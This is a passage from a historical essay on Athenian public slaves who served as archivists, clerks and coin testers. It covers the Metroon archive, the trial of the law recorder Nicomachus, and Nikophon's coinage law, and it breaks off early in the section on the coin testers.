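# Athenian Public Slaves as the State's Clerks, Police and Technical Experts

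## Athenian government and the slaves the city owned

Public slaves (*dēmosioi*, singular *dēmosios*) were slaves owned by a Greek city rather than by a private person. The best evidence for them comes from Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE, when the city was a democracy. Some kept the state's documents and accounts, tested its silver coins, guarded its prison and kept order at its meetings. Others cleaned streets and hauled stone. The citizens who gave them orders usually held office for only a year.

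### How the citizens governed

Adult male citizens could attend the Assembly, which voted on war, treaties, money and festivals. Blackwell (2003) notes in *Athenian Democracy* that it even voted on the rules for ferry boats. Women of citizen families, resident foreigners and slaves could not vote. The Assembly met four times in each of the ten periods of the political year. A herald asked who wished to speak, and the crowd usually voted by raising hands. The fullest ancient description of the system is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from the later fourth century BCE traditionally attributed to the philosopher Aristotle. By the time it was written, the city paid each man a drachma for an ordinary meeting and nine obols (a drachma and a half) for the main meeting of each period.

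The Assembly could vote only on business that the Council had first put on its agenda. The Council had 500 members, fifty from each of the ten citizen tribes, chosen by lot every year. When merchants from Citium in Cyprus wanted land for a temple of Aphrodite, a councillor named Antidotos moved that the Council bring them before the people, and the Council sent the request on without a recommendation. In the next period of the year, a man named Lykourgos proposed granting it, and the Assembly agreed. Each tribe's fifty councillors took a turn presiding together, and one of them was chosen by lot each day as chairman. He held the state seal and the keys to the treasuries and the archive for a night and a day, and could never serve as chairman again. Blackwell reckons that about half of all citizens would have served as chairman at some point in their lives.

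Courts of ordinary citizens over thirty made the final decision in most disputes, including those about officials. Juries of 201 or 401 heard private suits, and juries of 500 or more heard public ones, with 1,500 jurors for the most serious.

Magistrates handled day-to-day administration, usually in boards of five or ten. Separate boards inspected market goods, checked weights and measures, repaired temples, leased out mines and the right to collect taxes, and collected money owed to the city. The Athenians chose nearly all of these men by lot, but they elected their generals and other military officers, along with a few civilians such as the superintendent of springs. Lane (2024) cites an anonymous ancient critic of the democracy, known as Pseudo-Xenophon, who observed that the common people did not want generals chosen by lot because they knew they did better under the most capable commanders.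 In Lane's account, ancient democrats used election for particular purposes and regarded the lot as more democratic.

Offices filled by lot also rotated. A man could be general any number of times, but he could sit on the Council only twice and hold any other civilian office only once. Before he took up a post, he had to pass an examination. Examiners asked the nine archons, the city's senior annual magistrates, about their parents and grandparents, their family tombs and shrines, how they treated their parents, and whether they had paid their taxes and done their military service. None of the questions tested whether a man could do the job. An old law reserved the post of treasurer of Athena for the richest class of citizens, but by the later fourth century whoever drew the lot served, even if he was quite poor.

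At the end of his year in office, every magistrate had to hand his accounts to a board of ten auditors, who brought them before a court. If the jurors convicted him of embezzlement or taking bribes, he paid ten times the sum. For three days after he passed this audit, anyone could still lodge a complaint against him with an examiner who sat during market hours beside the statue of the tribe's hero. These rules guarded against dishonesty and kept anyone from settling into power, but they did nothing to carry knowledge from one year to the next. A new magistrate might have served on the Council or another board, but he and his colleagues were all new to their office.

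The sale of a confiscated farm shows how the city's annual boards depended on its public slaves. The buyer had ten years to pay. The board that sold the farm wrote the instalments on whitened tablets, sorted by due date, and brought them to the Council, where a *dēmosios* (public slave) took charge of them. On each payment day he took that day's list from the pigeonholes and gave it to the ten Receivers, the board that collected the city's revenue. They struck off each sum as it came in and returned the tablet to him. He kept the other lists apart so that nobody could strike off a debt before the money arrived. Over the ten years, ten different boards of Receivers handled the payments, and none of their members had held the post before, so they relied on the tablets and on a *dēmosios* who knew where to find the right one.

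Aristotle does not say how long this man served. Inscriptions do record slaves who outlasted their superiors, though the Athenian cases are modest. A slave named Opsigonus, for example, worked in the naval arsenals under two successive magistrates in the 320s BCE. The most striking example comes from Akmonia in Asia Minor under the Roman Empire, where a public slave named Hermogenes counted the Assembly's votes for seventeen years running.

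### A job and a legal condition

The historian Paulin Ismard points out in *The Single Body of the City* (2014) that the word *dēmosios* referred inseparably to a function, working for the city, and a personal condition, slavery.

Athenian law treated slaves as property. According to Lewis's *Slavery and Manumission*, an owner could put a slave to any work, hire him out, beat him, sell him, pledge him for a loan or leave him to an heir. Some slaves lived apart from their owner and worked at a trade, paying him a fixed sum from their earnings and keeping the rest only because he let them. When the city confiscated the property of a man named Adeimantus, it took his slave Aristarchus, a leather-worker, and all of Aristarchus' possessions too. Owners were also responsible for what their slaves did. One Athenian bought a slave named Midas, then discovered that a clause in the contract made him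 responsible for Midas' debts of five talents, or 30,000 drachmas, at a time when a craftsman might earn 500 drachmas a year.

The courts generally accepted a slave's evidence only if it was given under torture, which required the owner's consent. A man who killed someone else's slave could be tried, and the penalty was probably a fine. It is less clear what happened to an owner who killed his own slave. One speech by the orator Antiphon treats the killing as illegal, while another suggests that the owner only had to purify himself by ritual.

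Most of this law concerned private owners. A public slave belonged to the citizen body rather than to a single master, and this affected what he could own and how the law protected him. Historians usually divide the people of Athens into citizens, resident foreigners and slaves. The review *Status in Classical Athens* (2014) describes the classicist Deborah Kamen's argument, in a book of the same name, that this division reflects the Athenians' own ideology and that several groups had a status between these three.

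### Numbers, and the work most of them did

In the book later published in English as *Democracy's Slaves* (2017), Ismard estimates that Athens had 1,000 to 2,000 public slaves and 30,000 to 40,000 male citizens. These ranges allow for anything from one public slave for every fifteen citizens to one for every forty. Hunt (2016), in the review *Paulin Ismard*, rightly qualifies the estimate with "perhaps". The other population figures are no more certain. Ancient writers who put the number of citizens at 20,000 or 30,000 may have meant little more than "a great many", and modern estimates of all the slaves in Athens range from 50,000 to 200,000.

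The total must also have changed over time, so a single figure cannot describe the whole classical period. The largest known group, the slave archers who kept order in the city, began at 300 men and may have reached about a thousand by the late fifth century. If that higher number is right, the archers alone would equal the lower estimate for all public slaves. Evidence for their activity becomes very scarce after the first two decades of the fourth century.

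Much of the work took no special training. A board of five road commissioners used a gang of public slaves to maintain the roads. The city commissioners, who stopped people from blocking streets or dumping sewage near the walls, had slaves to remove the bodies of people who died in the street. Other public slaves worked in the mint. At Eleusis, the sanctuary west of Athens where the city was building in the later fourth century, some hauled stone to the site while another kept the accounts. Ismard remarks that the stone carrier and the accountant had little in common apart from being slaves, and that their purchase prices could have differed greatly. The Athenians knew some of the skilled men well enough to pick them by name, but the sweepers and hauliers are anonymous, and their share of the total is unknown, though it was probably large.

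### How the city bought, listed and paid them

Athens bought most of its public slaves. Athenian writers say the city bought the archers, and in the mid-fourth century Xenophon proposed that it build up a large city-owned slave workforce, which he envisaged only through buying. Ismard connects the growth of the practice in the fifth century with the city's wealth and empire, and with slave markets that had been expanding since the early sixth.

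The other ways of acquiring public slaves were minor. One of Demosthenes' speeches suggests that the city kept some of the slaves it confiscated from people who owed it money, but cities normally sold such slaves. Ismard reads these sales as deliberate policy, because a slave who had already had a master in the city had ties there and might not put the city's interests first. The clearest examples of slaves given as gifts come from outside Athens, such as those the kings of Bithynia and Pergamum gave to Delphi in the second century BCE. Some children of public slaves probably became public slaves too.

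It is unclear how a slave market supplied men who could read and keep accounts. Ismard supposes that there were fairly specialised markets where a city could look for the skill it wanted. In *Democracy’s Slaves*, a review of Ismard's book in the London Review of Books, Peter Green thinks a slave market was an unlikely place to find literate experts. He suggests that the first generation learned on the job and then trained successors who were not their relatives. Either explanation is possible, and private owners certainly did apprentice slaves to craftsmen under contract. Green also holds that the city banned anything that might let these posts become hereditary, but this is hard to reconcile with a case from the third century BCE. A public slave named Demetrius made the inventory at the shrine of Asclepius, and six years later a younger Demetrius, probably his son, seems to have had the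 same task.

After the city acquired a slave, officials very likely entered his name on a list that magistrates could consult. Several inscriptions record that the Assembly or the Council then chose a particular slave for a task by a show of hands, the same method the Assembly used to pass decrees.

Public slaves also received pay. Ismard judges from the building accounts at Eleusis in the 330s and 320s BCE that they earned about as much as magistrates did. At about that time, a member of the Council received five obols a day and each of the nine archons four obols for food. We can only guess whether the archive clerks and coin testers in the city were paid on the same scale as the men at Eleusis.

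### The evidence

No public slave of classical Athens left an account of his own work. The surviving evidence comes from citizens who were usually writing about something else, and Green calls it "too scanty" in his London Review of Books review.

Court speeches supply much of what historians know about slaves and the law, but they are partisan, and speakers rarely quoted a law in full. Some of the legal texts in the speeches are later forgeries. Orators also tried to shame men by calling them slaves when they had been freed or had never been slaves. Lewis warns that modern scholars have taken such insults as fact. This warning applies to any public slave whose story comes from a hostile speech.

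Comedy has a different weakness as a source. Aristophanes, the comic playwright of the late fifth and early fourth centuries, put the slave archers on stage for laughs, and he is a main source for what they did. The archers and this kind of comedy both fade from the record in the early fourth century, so the force may have been disbanded, or the Athenians may just have stopped writing plays that mentioned it.

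Inscriptions are the most reliable source. The Athenians carved decrees, temple inventories and building accounts into stone, often with the name of the slave who did the counting. But the surviving texts cover work involving money and sacred property more than other kinds of work, and modern editors have had to fill the gaps in broken stones.

The *Constitution of the Athenians* was one of 158 constitutions collected in the school of Aristotle, according to *Directions in the Study of Athenian Democracy*. It is precise about procedure, but its subject is the magistrates, so slaves appear mostly as a resource available to a board. Its description applies to the later fourth century rather than to the age of Pericles a hundred years earlier.

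The last sources are the dictionaries that scholars compiled under the Roman and Byzantine empires to explain old Athenian words. Kamen cites Harpocration's, which defines *dēmosioi* as "Thracians or other barbarian slaves". The compilers could read books that are now lost, but they worked at least five hundred years after the events.

Two modern books cover the whole subject. Oscar Jacob's *Les esclaves publics à Athènes* (1928) collected the Athenian evidence and sorted the slaves into workers, police and employees. Ismard's *La démocratie contre les experts* (2015), the French original of *Democracy's Slaves*, draws on inscriptions found since Jacob wrote, covers other Greek cities down to Roman times, and compares public slaves with the royal slaves of African and Asian states. Most of the evidence is still Athenian, and Hunt objects that Ismard sometimes combines the rest, from many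 centuries and forms of government, without enough justification.

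## The slaves who kept the state archive

The payment tablets for confiscated farms were a small part of the records that public slaves looked after. From the last decade of the fifth century BCE, the city kept its main archive in the Metroon, the shrine of the Mother of the Gods on the west side of the Agora, the main public square. *The Public Archives in Fourth-Century Athens* (West 1989) dates the surviving foundations to the second century BCE, so the layout of the rooms where the fourth-century slaves worked is unknown.

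### Holdings and staff

The Metroon's most important holdings were laws and decrees. According to *The Selective Inscribing of Laws and Decrees in Late Classical Athens*, officials deposited a papyrus copy of each one there, probably from about the time Athens revised its laws at the end of the fifth century. Most scholars assume the copies were on papyrus, but Faraguna, in *Documents, Public Information and the Historian*, finds only one document that supports this, a decree honouring a Samian named Poses, and the secretary had to give that papyrus to Poses himself. Some of the archive may have been on wooden tablets. The slaves also looked after accounts, lists of payments due to the city, and sworn statements by men who had refused a public duty.

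Athens kept documents for years before it used the Metroon. Some time after 410 BCE, the politician Andocides had a secretary read out a decree granting him immunity for turning informer in 415. As Faraguna notes, the decree was still on file in the Council house, although two oligarchic governments had ruled the city in the meantime. We do not know who looked after these earlier documents, and the slaves' part in the archive is clear only for the fourth century.

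By then the citizen in charge was the prytany secretary, named after the prytanies, the ten periods of the political year. The Athenians chose a new one by lot every year. According to Aristotle, in Faraguna's translation, he had charge of the documents, kept the texts of decrees, checked all other records and attended the Council's meetings. The people elected another secretary, whose only duty was to read documents aloud to the Assembly and the Council. According to Ismard, all the slaves in the Metroon worked under the prytany secretary from the middle of the fourth century.

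Readers of the sources in English can easily miss these slaves. The translation of Aristotle on IntraText, an online library, calls the man who took charge of the payment tablets a "public clerk". The 1926 translation of Demosthenes' *On the False Embassy* has a "public caretaker" in charge of the archive. The Greek word in both places is *dēmosios*.

Demosthenes' speech is the most direct evidence that a slave ran the archive from day to day. In 343 BCE he prosecuted his rival Aeschines over his conduct as an ambassador to Philip II of Macedon, accusing him of attending Philip's victory banquet after Philip crushed the Phocians, who were allies of Athens, in 346. Demosthenes cited two documents about who had agreed to go on that mission: a sworn refusal to serve, which West takes to be Demosthenes' own, and a decree with Aeschines' name in it. In West's literal translation, the refusal was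 in the Metroon among the records "over which the public slave has charge". Demosthenes mentions the slave only in passing and does not name him, so he evidently expected several hundred jurors to know that there was such a man.

### From the vote to the stone

A grant from the end of the fourth century is known at almost every stage, though no Athenian document is known at all of them. It gave a resident foreigner *isoteleia*, a tax status that put him on the same footing as citizens. We have to reconstruct the missing stages from other decrees.

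The Council put the proposal on the agenda and the Assembly voted for it. The proposer was probably responsible for the wording. The secretary then added a heading, which might give the year, the tribe on duty and the chairman who had put the motion to the vote. Secretaries never settled on a fixed form, and some gave much more detail than others.

The text then went to the Metroon. Faraguna thinks the archive was probably arranged by year and prytany. West argues that the chairman's name could narrow the search to one meeting. From about the 380s, the chairman of the Assembly came from one of the nine tribes not then on duty. He served for one day and only once in a prytany, so within that prytany his name identified the day. West also suspects that the archive copies gave the month and day before the stones did. Aeschines cites the month and day of decrees from 346, but the earliest surviving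 stone that includes them dates from 341/0.

West's argument is better than the earlier one because it starts from the headings of actual decrees. Earlier scholars had argued that, since many documents had no date, the archivist must have known the date from where each one lay. The historian Rosalind Thomas called this "not only speculative, but optimistic". West's argument is still a reconstruction, since no ancient author describes how the slaves filed decrees.

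Slaves fetched documents for people who needed them. In an inscription from the late fourth century (IG II² 1492), a slave named Skylax brings accounts that a magistrate needs. Ismard cites another inscription (IG II² 463) as evidence that magistrates regularly consulted the archive. That inscription mentions the Metroon, but West warns that modern editors have restored much of the text, so the Skylax inscription is the safer example.

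In the inscription of the *isoteleia* grant (IG II² 583), a public slave has the job of copying the decision from the archive so that a mason can cut it on a marble slab. Slaves did not do all the copying, however. When the Athenians had a slave list the objects in a storeroom on the Acropolis, they told the prytany secretary and other secretaries to make the copies.

Masons cut a decree on stone only if the Assembly ordered it. West points out that such an order would make little sense unless another copy already existed. Sometimes the order came years after the decree. Athens passed four decrees about Methone, a small city in Macedonia, over several years in the 420s, and then had all four cut on one stone. Sickinger (1999), in *Literacy, Documents, and Archives in the Ancient Athenian Democracy*, infers that the three older texts had been kept in the secretaries' records.

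Records of money owed to the city differed from the others because officials expected to erase them. They included instalments on confiscated property and ten-year leases of sacred land. The King-archon, one of the nine archons, brought the lease records to the Council on whitened tablets. All these payments fell due in the ninth prytany, when the city collected the most money and the slave therefore had the most lists to find. According to Aristotle, the Receivers struck off each payment in the Council chamber, in front of the Council. If a man missed a payment, they noted it on the tablet, and he had to pay double the shortfall or go to prison. A slave who brought out the wrong list could therefore cause serious trouble for a buyer as well as for the treasury.

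### Whether a citizen could find a decree

Aeschines told jurors in 343 that they kept the dates and texts of decrees "for all time in the public archives", along with the names of the men who put them to the vote. In 330 he had a decree from 346 read out in court. He pointed out that Philocrates had proposed it and Demosthenes had put it to the vote, and he told the jurors how easily anyone could check. West takes this claim seriously because Demosthenes, who had every reason to object, accused Aeschines of misusing documents but never said that the archive was closed to the public or that a document was false.

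West concludes that an ordinary citizen could consult the records with the slave's help. If the citizen knew roughly when the Assembly had passed a decree, the slave could find it easily. Finding everything that one politician had proposed would have taken more searching.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two of the most experienced politicians in Athens. Aeschines' remark shows that jurors would not have found the idea of looking up a decree absurd, but it is much weaker evidence that many of them ever did so. Thomas accepts that fourth-century Athenians had become used to documents, but she doubts that they were used to consulting archives. Reading was another obstacle. Sickinger reports the historian William Harris's estimate that no more than ten or fifteen percent of adults in the Greek and Roman worlds could read and write. The figure is disputed, but many Athenians must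 have needed someone to find a decree and read it to them.

Athenians could follow current business without going to the archive. Officials posted notices of upcoming meetings, proposed laws and lawsuits on wooden boards, and a herald or secretary often read texts aloud. For older decisions, speakers in court often cited the stone slabs, which anyone could walk up to. The slave's help mattered most for a decision that was no longer on the boards and had never been carved on stone.

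### How much freedom the slaves had

Ismard, drawing on Sickinger's book about the archive, infers that the secretary's authority did not extend to classifying, preserving and copying documents, and says that the slaves "clearly" had some autonomy in this work. They probably did, since the secretary had to attend the Council, had only a year to learn the job, and took over an archive that other people had put in order. But "clearly" is too strong, because no surviving text shows a slave deciding how to file or copy anything, and Aristotle puts the secretary in charge of the documents without making an exception for this work.

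Some citizens in the administration could also write. Faraguna lists secretaries who served the Council, the treasurers of Athena and the public building boards in the fifth century, all of them citizens. The advantage of an archive slave was that he could stay when the secretary left, although it is unknown how long any of these slaves stayed in the Metroon.

The Athenians evidently valued the slaves who served the Council, many of whom worked in the archive. Ismard notes that these slaves had reserved seats in the theatre of Dionysus from the fifth century. An inscription of 343/2 BCE includes them among the people the city honoured for serving the Council, and by the end of the fourth century the city honoured them regularly.

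### What a dishonest archivist could do

A slave in this position could have done a good deal of damage. He could have claimed that he could not find a decree a litigant needed, warned a politician that his opponent had been asking for one, or changed a text. The whitened tablets would have been the easiest to tamper with, because officials routinely erased entries on them and an improper erasure would have looked much like a proper one.

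Some ordinary procedures made it harder for the slave to tamper with the records. The citizen who chaired the Council for the day held the keys to the archive, so the slave presumably needed him to open it. Because the Receivers cancelled debts in front of the Council, a slave who erased a debt on his own would have had no witnesses to the payment. The city also posted its debtors' names on a board on the Acropolis.

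Copies on stone were a stronger safeguard where they existed. Sickinger reports that Günther Klaffenbach, a specialist in Greek inscriptions, argued that the Greeks treated the text on stone as no less valid than the one in the archive. If so, a slave could not have changed an inscribed decree by altering the archive copy, and anyone could have pointed out the mismatch.

Most decrees probably had no such protection. Sickinger counted 240 laws and decrees on stone from before 403/2 BCE, and only nine deal with domestic matters outside religion. Honours and foreign affairs make up about half. He concludes that the Athenians chose what to inscribe and left the rest on wood or papyrus. Faraguna rejects M. J. Osborne's argument that they inscribed every decree, partly because honours for foreigners are so common among the surviving stones. He also notes that some decrees treat a stone copy as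 an extra honour that the Assembly had to grant. Faraguna's case is stronger, so for much of the city's internal business the archive copy was the only lasting one.

The remaining protection was that somebody might object. In the late 390s BCE, opponents of a man named Mantitheos cited a wooden tablet as proof that he had served in the cavalry under the Thirty Tyrants, the oligarchs who ruled Athens in 404/3. He replied that the list on it was unreliable because people had altered it. As Sickinger observes, another speaker was still citing the same tablet ten years later. Athenians could attack a written record in court, but only if someone knew or suspected that the text was wrong, and a person who had never seen the original would have had little reason to suspect it.

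The only story of tampering at the Metroon is about a citizen. Alcibiades, a leading politician and general of the late fifth century, is supposed to have erased a legal charge against a man who had asked him for help. West adds "if true", and the caution is fair because the story comes from Athenaeus, who wrote some six hundred years later. No slave in the Athenian archive is known to have been accused of forgery, but with so few sources, this does not prove that the slaves were honest.

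### Tryphon of Tlos

The case of a public slave who did get into trouble over his archive comes from Tlos, a small city in Lycia, now south-western Turkey. It dates from the middle of the first century CE, almost four hundred years after Demosthenes' speech, when Lycia had just come under direct Roman rule. According to a commentary on Heurist, a research database, the emperor Claudius had chosen Quintus Veranius to turn Lycia into a province.

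Veranius, the governor, issued an edict attacking Tryphon, the public slave in charge of the city's archives. According to Ismard, Tryphon was flogged because documents in his charge contained additions and deletions. It is unclear whether he made the changes himself or only let altered documents through. Veranius said the flogging should be a lesson to other public slaves who might show the same "flippancy", a word that fits carelessness better than forgery.

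Tryphon worked under Veranius, who governed a province for the emperor and had far more power than any Athenian secretary. The prytany secretary was a citizen chosen by lot who left office within the year. The case is therefore poor evidence for how Athens disciplined its archivists. It does show that a slave could have enough control over a city's documents for a Roman governor to worry about how he used it, and that he could be flogged for faults in them.

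## Nicomachus, the clerk accused of rewriting the laws

In about 399 BCE the Athenians tried a citizen named Nicomachus, who had spent ten years collecting and publishing the city's laws. His accusers said he had added and deleted laws for money, and that his father had been a public slave. If they were right about his father, Nicomachus had both the skills of a public slave and the rights of a citizen. His case therefore bears on whether the Athenians feared expertise itself or only expertise in people with political standing.

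The main source is *Against Nicomachus* (translated 1930), a speech that Lysias, a professional speechwriter, wrote for one of the prosecutors. Nicomachus' defence is lost and the verdict is unknown. Oranges (2018) argues in *Nicomaco a processo* that Lysias' speech was a supporting one, which would explain why it is so vague about the formal charge. If so, most of the prosecution's case is lost too.

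### The revision of the laws

In the late fifth century Athens had no single collection of its laws. They were written on stone slabs and wooden tablets in different parts of the city, and some contradicted others. Volonaki's *The Re-publication of the Athenian Laws* (2001) notes that the city had no procedure for repealing laws that had gone out of use. In 411 an oligarchy known as the Four Hundred briefly replaced the democracy, which left people even less sure which laws still applied.

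In 410 the restored democracy appointed a board of *anagrapheis*, or "writers-up", to collect and publish the laws. We do not know how many members it had, and Nicomachus is the only member whose name survives. The board worked until 404, when Athens lost its long war with Sparta and the Thirty took power. After the democracy returned in 403, it appointed Nicomachus again, and he worked on the calendar of public sacrifices until 399.

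Miśkiewicz (2025), in *Anagrapheis ton nomon and the 'Evolving Law Reform'*, argues that the Athenians elected the anagrapheis (recorders of the laws) rather than choosing them by lot. Nicomachus's prosecutor does blame the jurors, as representatives of the people, for choosing him. If Miśkiewicz is right, this was one of the few civilian posts for which the Athenians wanted a man who already knew the work.

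### The delay

According to the speaker, the city gave Nicomachus four months to write up the laws of Solon, the early sixth-century lawgiver, but he stayed in office for six years. In his second term he spent four years on a job that he could supposedly have done in thirty days.

The four-month limit may well come from the decree that appointed Nicomachus, but it was never realistic. The Athenians credited Solon with almost all their laws, including many much later ones, so "the laws of Solon" could mean nearly every law in force. Volonaki points out that Athens had never attempted such a task and could not have known how long it would take.

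An inscription supports her. In 409/8 the Assembly ordered the board to publish the homicide law of Draco, a lawgiver earlier than Solon. The board was to get the text from the King-archon and, together with the secretary of the Council, have it cut on a stone slab in front of the Royal Stoa, a public building in the Agora. By then the four months must have run out, but the Assembly evidently knew that the board was still at work and gave it another task.

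The thirty days are harder to explain. Volonaki suggests that the speaker took the figure from a decree of 403, proposed by the politician Teisamenus, which gave a different board a month to draft additional laws. But the decree survives only in the manuscripts of a speech by Andocides, and Mirko Canevaro and Edward Harris consider it a forgery. Hansen (2016), who defends the decree, notes that both scholars trust Lysias' speech and the inscription of Draco's law.

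The speaker also undermines his own complaint. He begins by accusing Nicomachus of extending his own term, but near the end Lysias has him scold the jurors for letting the same men control important business "for a long period", which means the people had agreed to the arrangement.

The speaker's claim that Nicomachus never submitted accounts is also doubtful. Volonaki reasons that the democracy would hardly have reappointed a man who had not passed his audit. Oranges thinks the trial itself grew out of the audit at the end of Nicomachus's second term. If so, the city was already examining his conduct when the speaker made this claim.

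### Adding and deleting laws

The speaker says Nicomachus took money every day to insert some laws and erase others. Opponents in court produced contradictory laws, and both claimed they got them from him.

Miśkiewicz suggests an innocent explanation, which he admits is a hypothesis. The laws already contradicted each other, and the board's search revealed this. Litigants heard about the search, asked Nicomachus for laws that might help them, and then named him in court as their authority. This fits what we know about the state of the laws, but it does not rule out bribery, because litigants who came to Nicomachus for laws could have paid him for them.

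Inserting and erasing were also part of the job. Miśkiewicz notes that Greek writers used the same or related verbs for changes to wooden tablets, such as those on which the Receivers struck off payments. The speaker may therefore have been describing ordinary drafting as if it were fraud. Miśkiewicz and Volonaki both believe the Assembly had the final decision on the texts. This is likely, although the decree about Draco's law does not mention a vote on the finished copy.

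A law about the Council, inscribed in about 409, suggests that the board copied carefully. The original was damaged, and at one point the copyist seems to have put dots where he could not read the letters, although modern editors can easily guess the missing word. The stone does not name the board, but most historians attribute it to Nicomachus and his colleagues. Men this cautious seem unlikely to have rewritten the laws at will. But this is only one text, and no one would have had a reason to bribe them over that word.

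### The trial of Cleophon

The most damaging story concerns Cleophon, a politician who opposed the oligarchs. After Athens lost its fleet in 405, he accused the Council of conspiring against the city. A councillor named Satyrus persuaded the Council to arrest him and send him to court. Cleophon's enemies feared that the jurors would not sentence him to death. According to Lysias, they persuaded Nicomachus to produce a law that let the councillors judge the case alongside the jurors, and he produced it on the day of the trial. The court condemned Cleophon to death.

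Miśkiewicz regards this as a slanderous account of routine work. He thinks Nicomachus simply made public a law he had found in his research. The speaker's wording is consistent with this, because he says that Nicomachus "exhibited" the law and never quite says that he invented it. But the timing would be suspicious even if the law was genuine. Nobody could have looked it up in a published collection, so Cleophon's supporters would have had little chance to challenge it that day.

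Nicomachus was probably not an oligarch. His accuser admits that he went into exile under the Thirty, and the restored democracy gave him his job back. In Aristophanes' comedy *Frogs*, staged in 405, the god of the underworld invites Cleophon and a man named Nicomachus to kill themselves. If this is the same Nicomachus, Aristophanes was mocking the two men together shortly before Cleophon's trial, when Nicomachus supposedly helped to destroy him. The accuser also spends some time denying that he himself had belonged to the Four Hundred. Historians generally think that the accuser had ties to the oligarchs and that Nicomachus was a democrat.

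### The cost of the sacrifices

The formal charge probably concerned the sacrifices. The speaker says that Nicomachus listed more of them than the people had ordered, which cost the city an extra six talents a year for two years. In the year before the trial, the city had failed to perform traditional sacrifices worth three talents. Without the additions, he argues, it could have paid for these and had three talents left over. He calls witnesses only for this point.

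Lysias also has him tell the jurors that a Council with too little revenue was driven to accept impeachments and confiscate citizens' property. Nicomachus' answer survives only because his opponent reported it. He said he had written "piety and not parsimony", and that the people could erase his work if they did not like it. Miśkiewicz takes this as a reminder that the final decision had been the people's.

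Fragments of the calendar survive from both of his terms. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Sacrificial Calendar of Athens (later phase)* has prices beside the offerings and headings that identify the older lists they came from. A lamb for the mythical king Erechtheus, for example, comes "from the month-by-month" list. The fragments in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Sacrificial Calendar of Athens (earlier phase)* also include prices, along with a priestess's perquisites and payments for wood. The headings suggest that the board kept track of its sources. Too little of the calendar survives to calculate the whole programme's cost or check the figure of twelve talents.

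Historians also disagree about which sources the Assembly had told Nicomachus to use. The speaker says that the city should perform the sacrifices listed on the *kyrbeis*, the old tablets that carried Solon's laws, but the next words are garbled in the manuscripts. The eighteenth-century editor Taylor changed them to "and the pillars", which would include sacrifices introduced after Solon. In 2006 Max Nelson proposed "and not in excess", which would restrict Nicomachus to the tablets. Davis accepts Nelson's reading in *Rites and Wrongs* (2024). If it is correct, the speaker could treat any newer sacrifice as a breach of instructions. But he had good reason to describe the instructions narrowly, and he never has the decree read out in court.

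At some point workmen erased a large part of the calendar, and some historians have inferred that Nicomachus lost his case. Edwin Carawan's *The case against Nikomachos* (2010) connects the erasure with the aim of the prosecution, which he thinks was to cancel religious obligations introduced between 403 and 401, when Athens and Eleusis were separate communities. Oranges replies that the erasure could have followed a separate case against whoever had proposed the new sacrifices. Davis thinks that Nicomachus was probably acquitted and that the city may have cut the calendar back rather than erasing it. The erasure does not establish the verdict, since the Athenians could have dropped expensive sacrifices without convicting the man who wrote them down.

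### His father

Miśkiewicz treats the claim that Nicomachus' father was a public slave as a stock insult that litigants used to cast doubt on an opponent's citizenship. The speaker does not name the father or offer any evidence about him, and says the story would take too long to tell. Later he calls Nicomachus himself a former slave and says that the jurors ought to sell him. Yet Nicomachus was certainly a citizen by the time of the trial. The speaker hints that the people had given him citizenship as a favour, but does not explain when or why.

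Oranges is more willing to accept the story and describes Nicomachus as the son of a former slave who apparently became a citizen late. This is possible, but it rests on the word of a hostile speaker. Even if the speaker made it up, he must have expected the jurors to believe that a public slave's son could become a citizen and an expert on the laws.

### Free under-secretaries

The speaker also says that Nicomachus had been an under-secretary, a paid assistant clerk to a board of magistrates. Many under-secretaries were free citizens. The speaker mentions that the same man could not be under-secretary to the same magistracy twice, so he could presumably move to another board the next year but could not stay with one board as its members changed.

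The speaker is the only source for this rule, and he neither quotes a law nor explains the rule's purpose. But many jurors must have served on boards that employed such clerks, so he would have been foolish to invent it. The rule would have stopped a clerk from getting to know a board's business much better than each new set of magistrates did. It may also have simply extended the practice of rotation, to share out paid work among citizens.

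No surviving source mentions a similar limit for public slaves. The arsenal slave Opsigonus stayed on under a second magistrate, which an under-secretary could not have done if the rule still applied in the 320s. A slave could therefore build up experience in a post that a free clerk had to leave.

Citizens sometimes scorned free clerks. The speaker tells the jurors that they already blame people like Nicomachus for corrupting the magistracies. In *Frogs*, Aristophanes complains that the city is full of under-secretaries who deceive the people. Volonaki compares the insults in *On the False Embassy*, where Demosthenes mocked Aeschines for working as an under-secretary before he became an ambassador. It was embarrassing for a citizen to have worked for wages, writing at other men's orders as slaves did. But the job had not kept Aeschines out of politics, and the jurors at his trial acquitted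 him.

### Expertise and political standing

The historian S. C. Todd (1996) gave his study *Lysias, Against Nikomakhos* the subtitle "the Fate of the Expert in Athenian Law", and Ismard also places Nicomachus among the experts in a democracy run by amateurs. Oranges doubts that the trial was an attack by amateurs on a class of experts, and thinks it more likely that an ordinary citizen was answering for alleged failures in office. Volonaki takes a middle view, arguing that the Athenians kept the board in office because its members knew the law, and that this long tenure then made people suspicious of them.

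Nicomachus' political standing seems to have troubled his opponents more than his skill did. His accuser attacks him for rising from slave to citizen and from under-secretary to "lawgiver", and warns the jurors about his powerful friends. According to Lysias, some members of the government were going to speak for him and had already asked the prosecutors to drop the case. His career also does not fit a general fear of expertise, since the Athenians kept him at work for ten years and reappointed him after a civil war.

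The comparison with the archive slaves is imperfect, though, because Nicomachus had more power over the laws than they did. He helped decide which old texts the city would publish as its current law, while they stored and copied texts that others had approved. Some Athenians might have distrusted anyone with that power, slave or free.

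## The coin testers and the keepers of weights and measures

Some public slaves made decisions that citizens had to accept. The coin testers (*dokimastai*, singular *dokimastēs*) judged whether silver coins were genuine, and a seller who refused a coin that a tester had approved could lose everything he had on sale that day. Their instructions survive almost complete in a law that Nikophon proposed in 375/4 BCE. Excavators found the law in 1970 on a marble slab built into the wall of a drain in front of the Royal Stoa. Stroud published it in *An Athenian Law on Silver Coinage* (1974). His translation agrees on most points with the one in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC*, but they differ on one important damaged passage.

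### Why sellers refused Athenian silver

Athenian silver coins, which historians call owls, had the head of Athena on one side and an owl on the other. The first clause of Nikophon's law ordered everyone to accept an owl if it was silver and had the official stamp. Stroud infers that shopkeepers had been refusing the city's own coins because they feared counterfeits. No ancient writer mentions such refusals, but without them the law would have had little purpose. In 376 a Spartan blockade of Piraeus, the port of Athens, had brought the city close to famine, and Stroud suggests that high grain prices tempted forgers.

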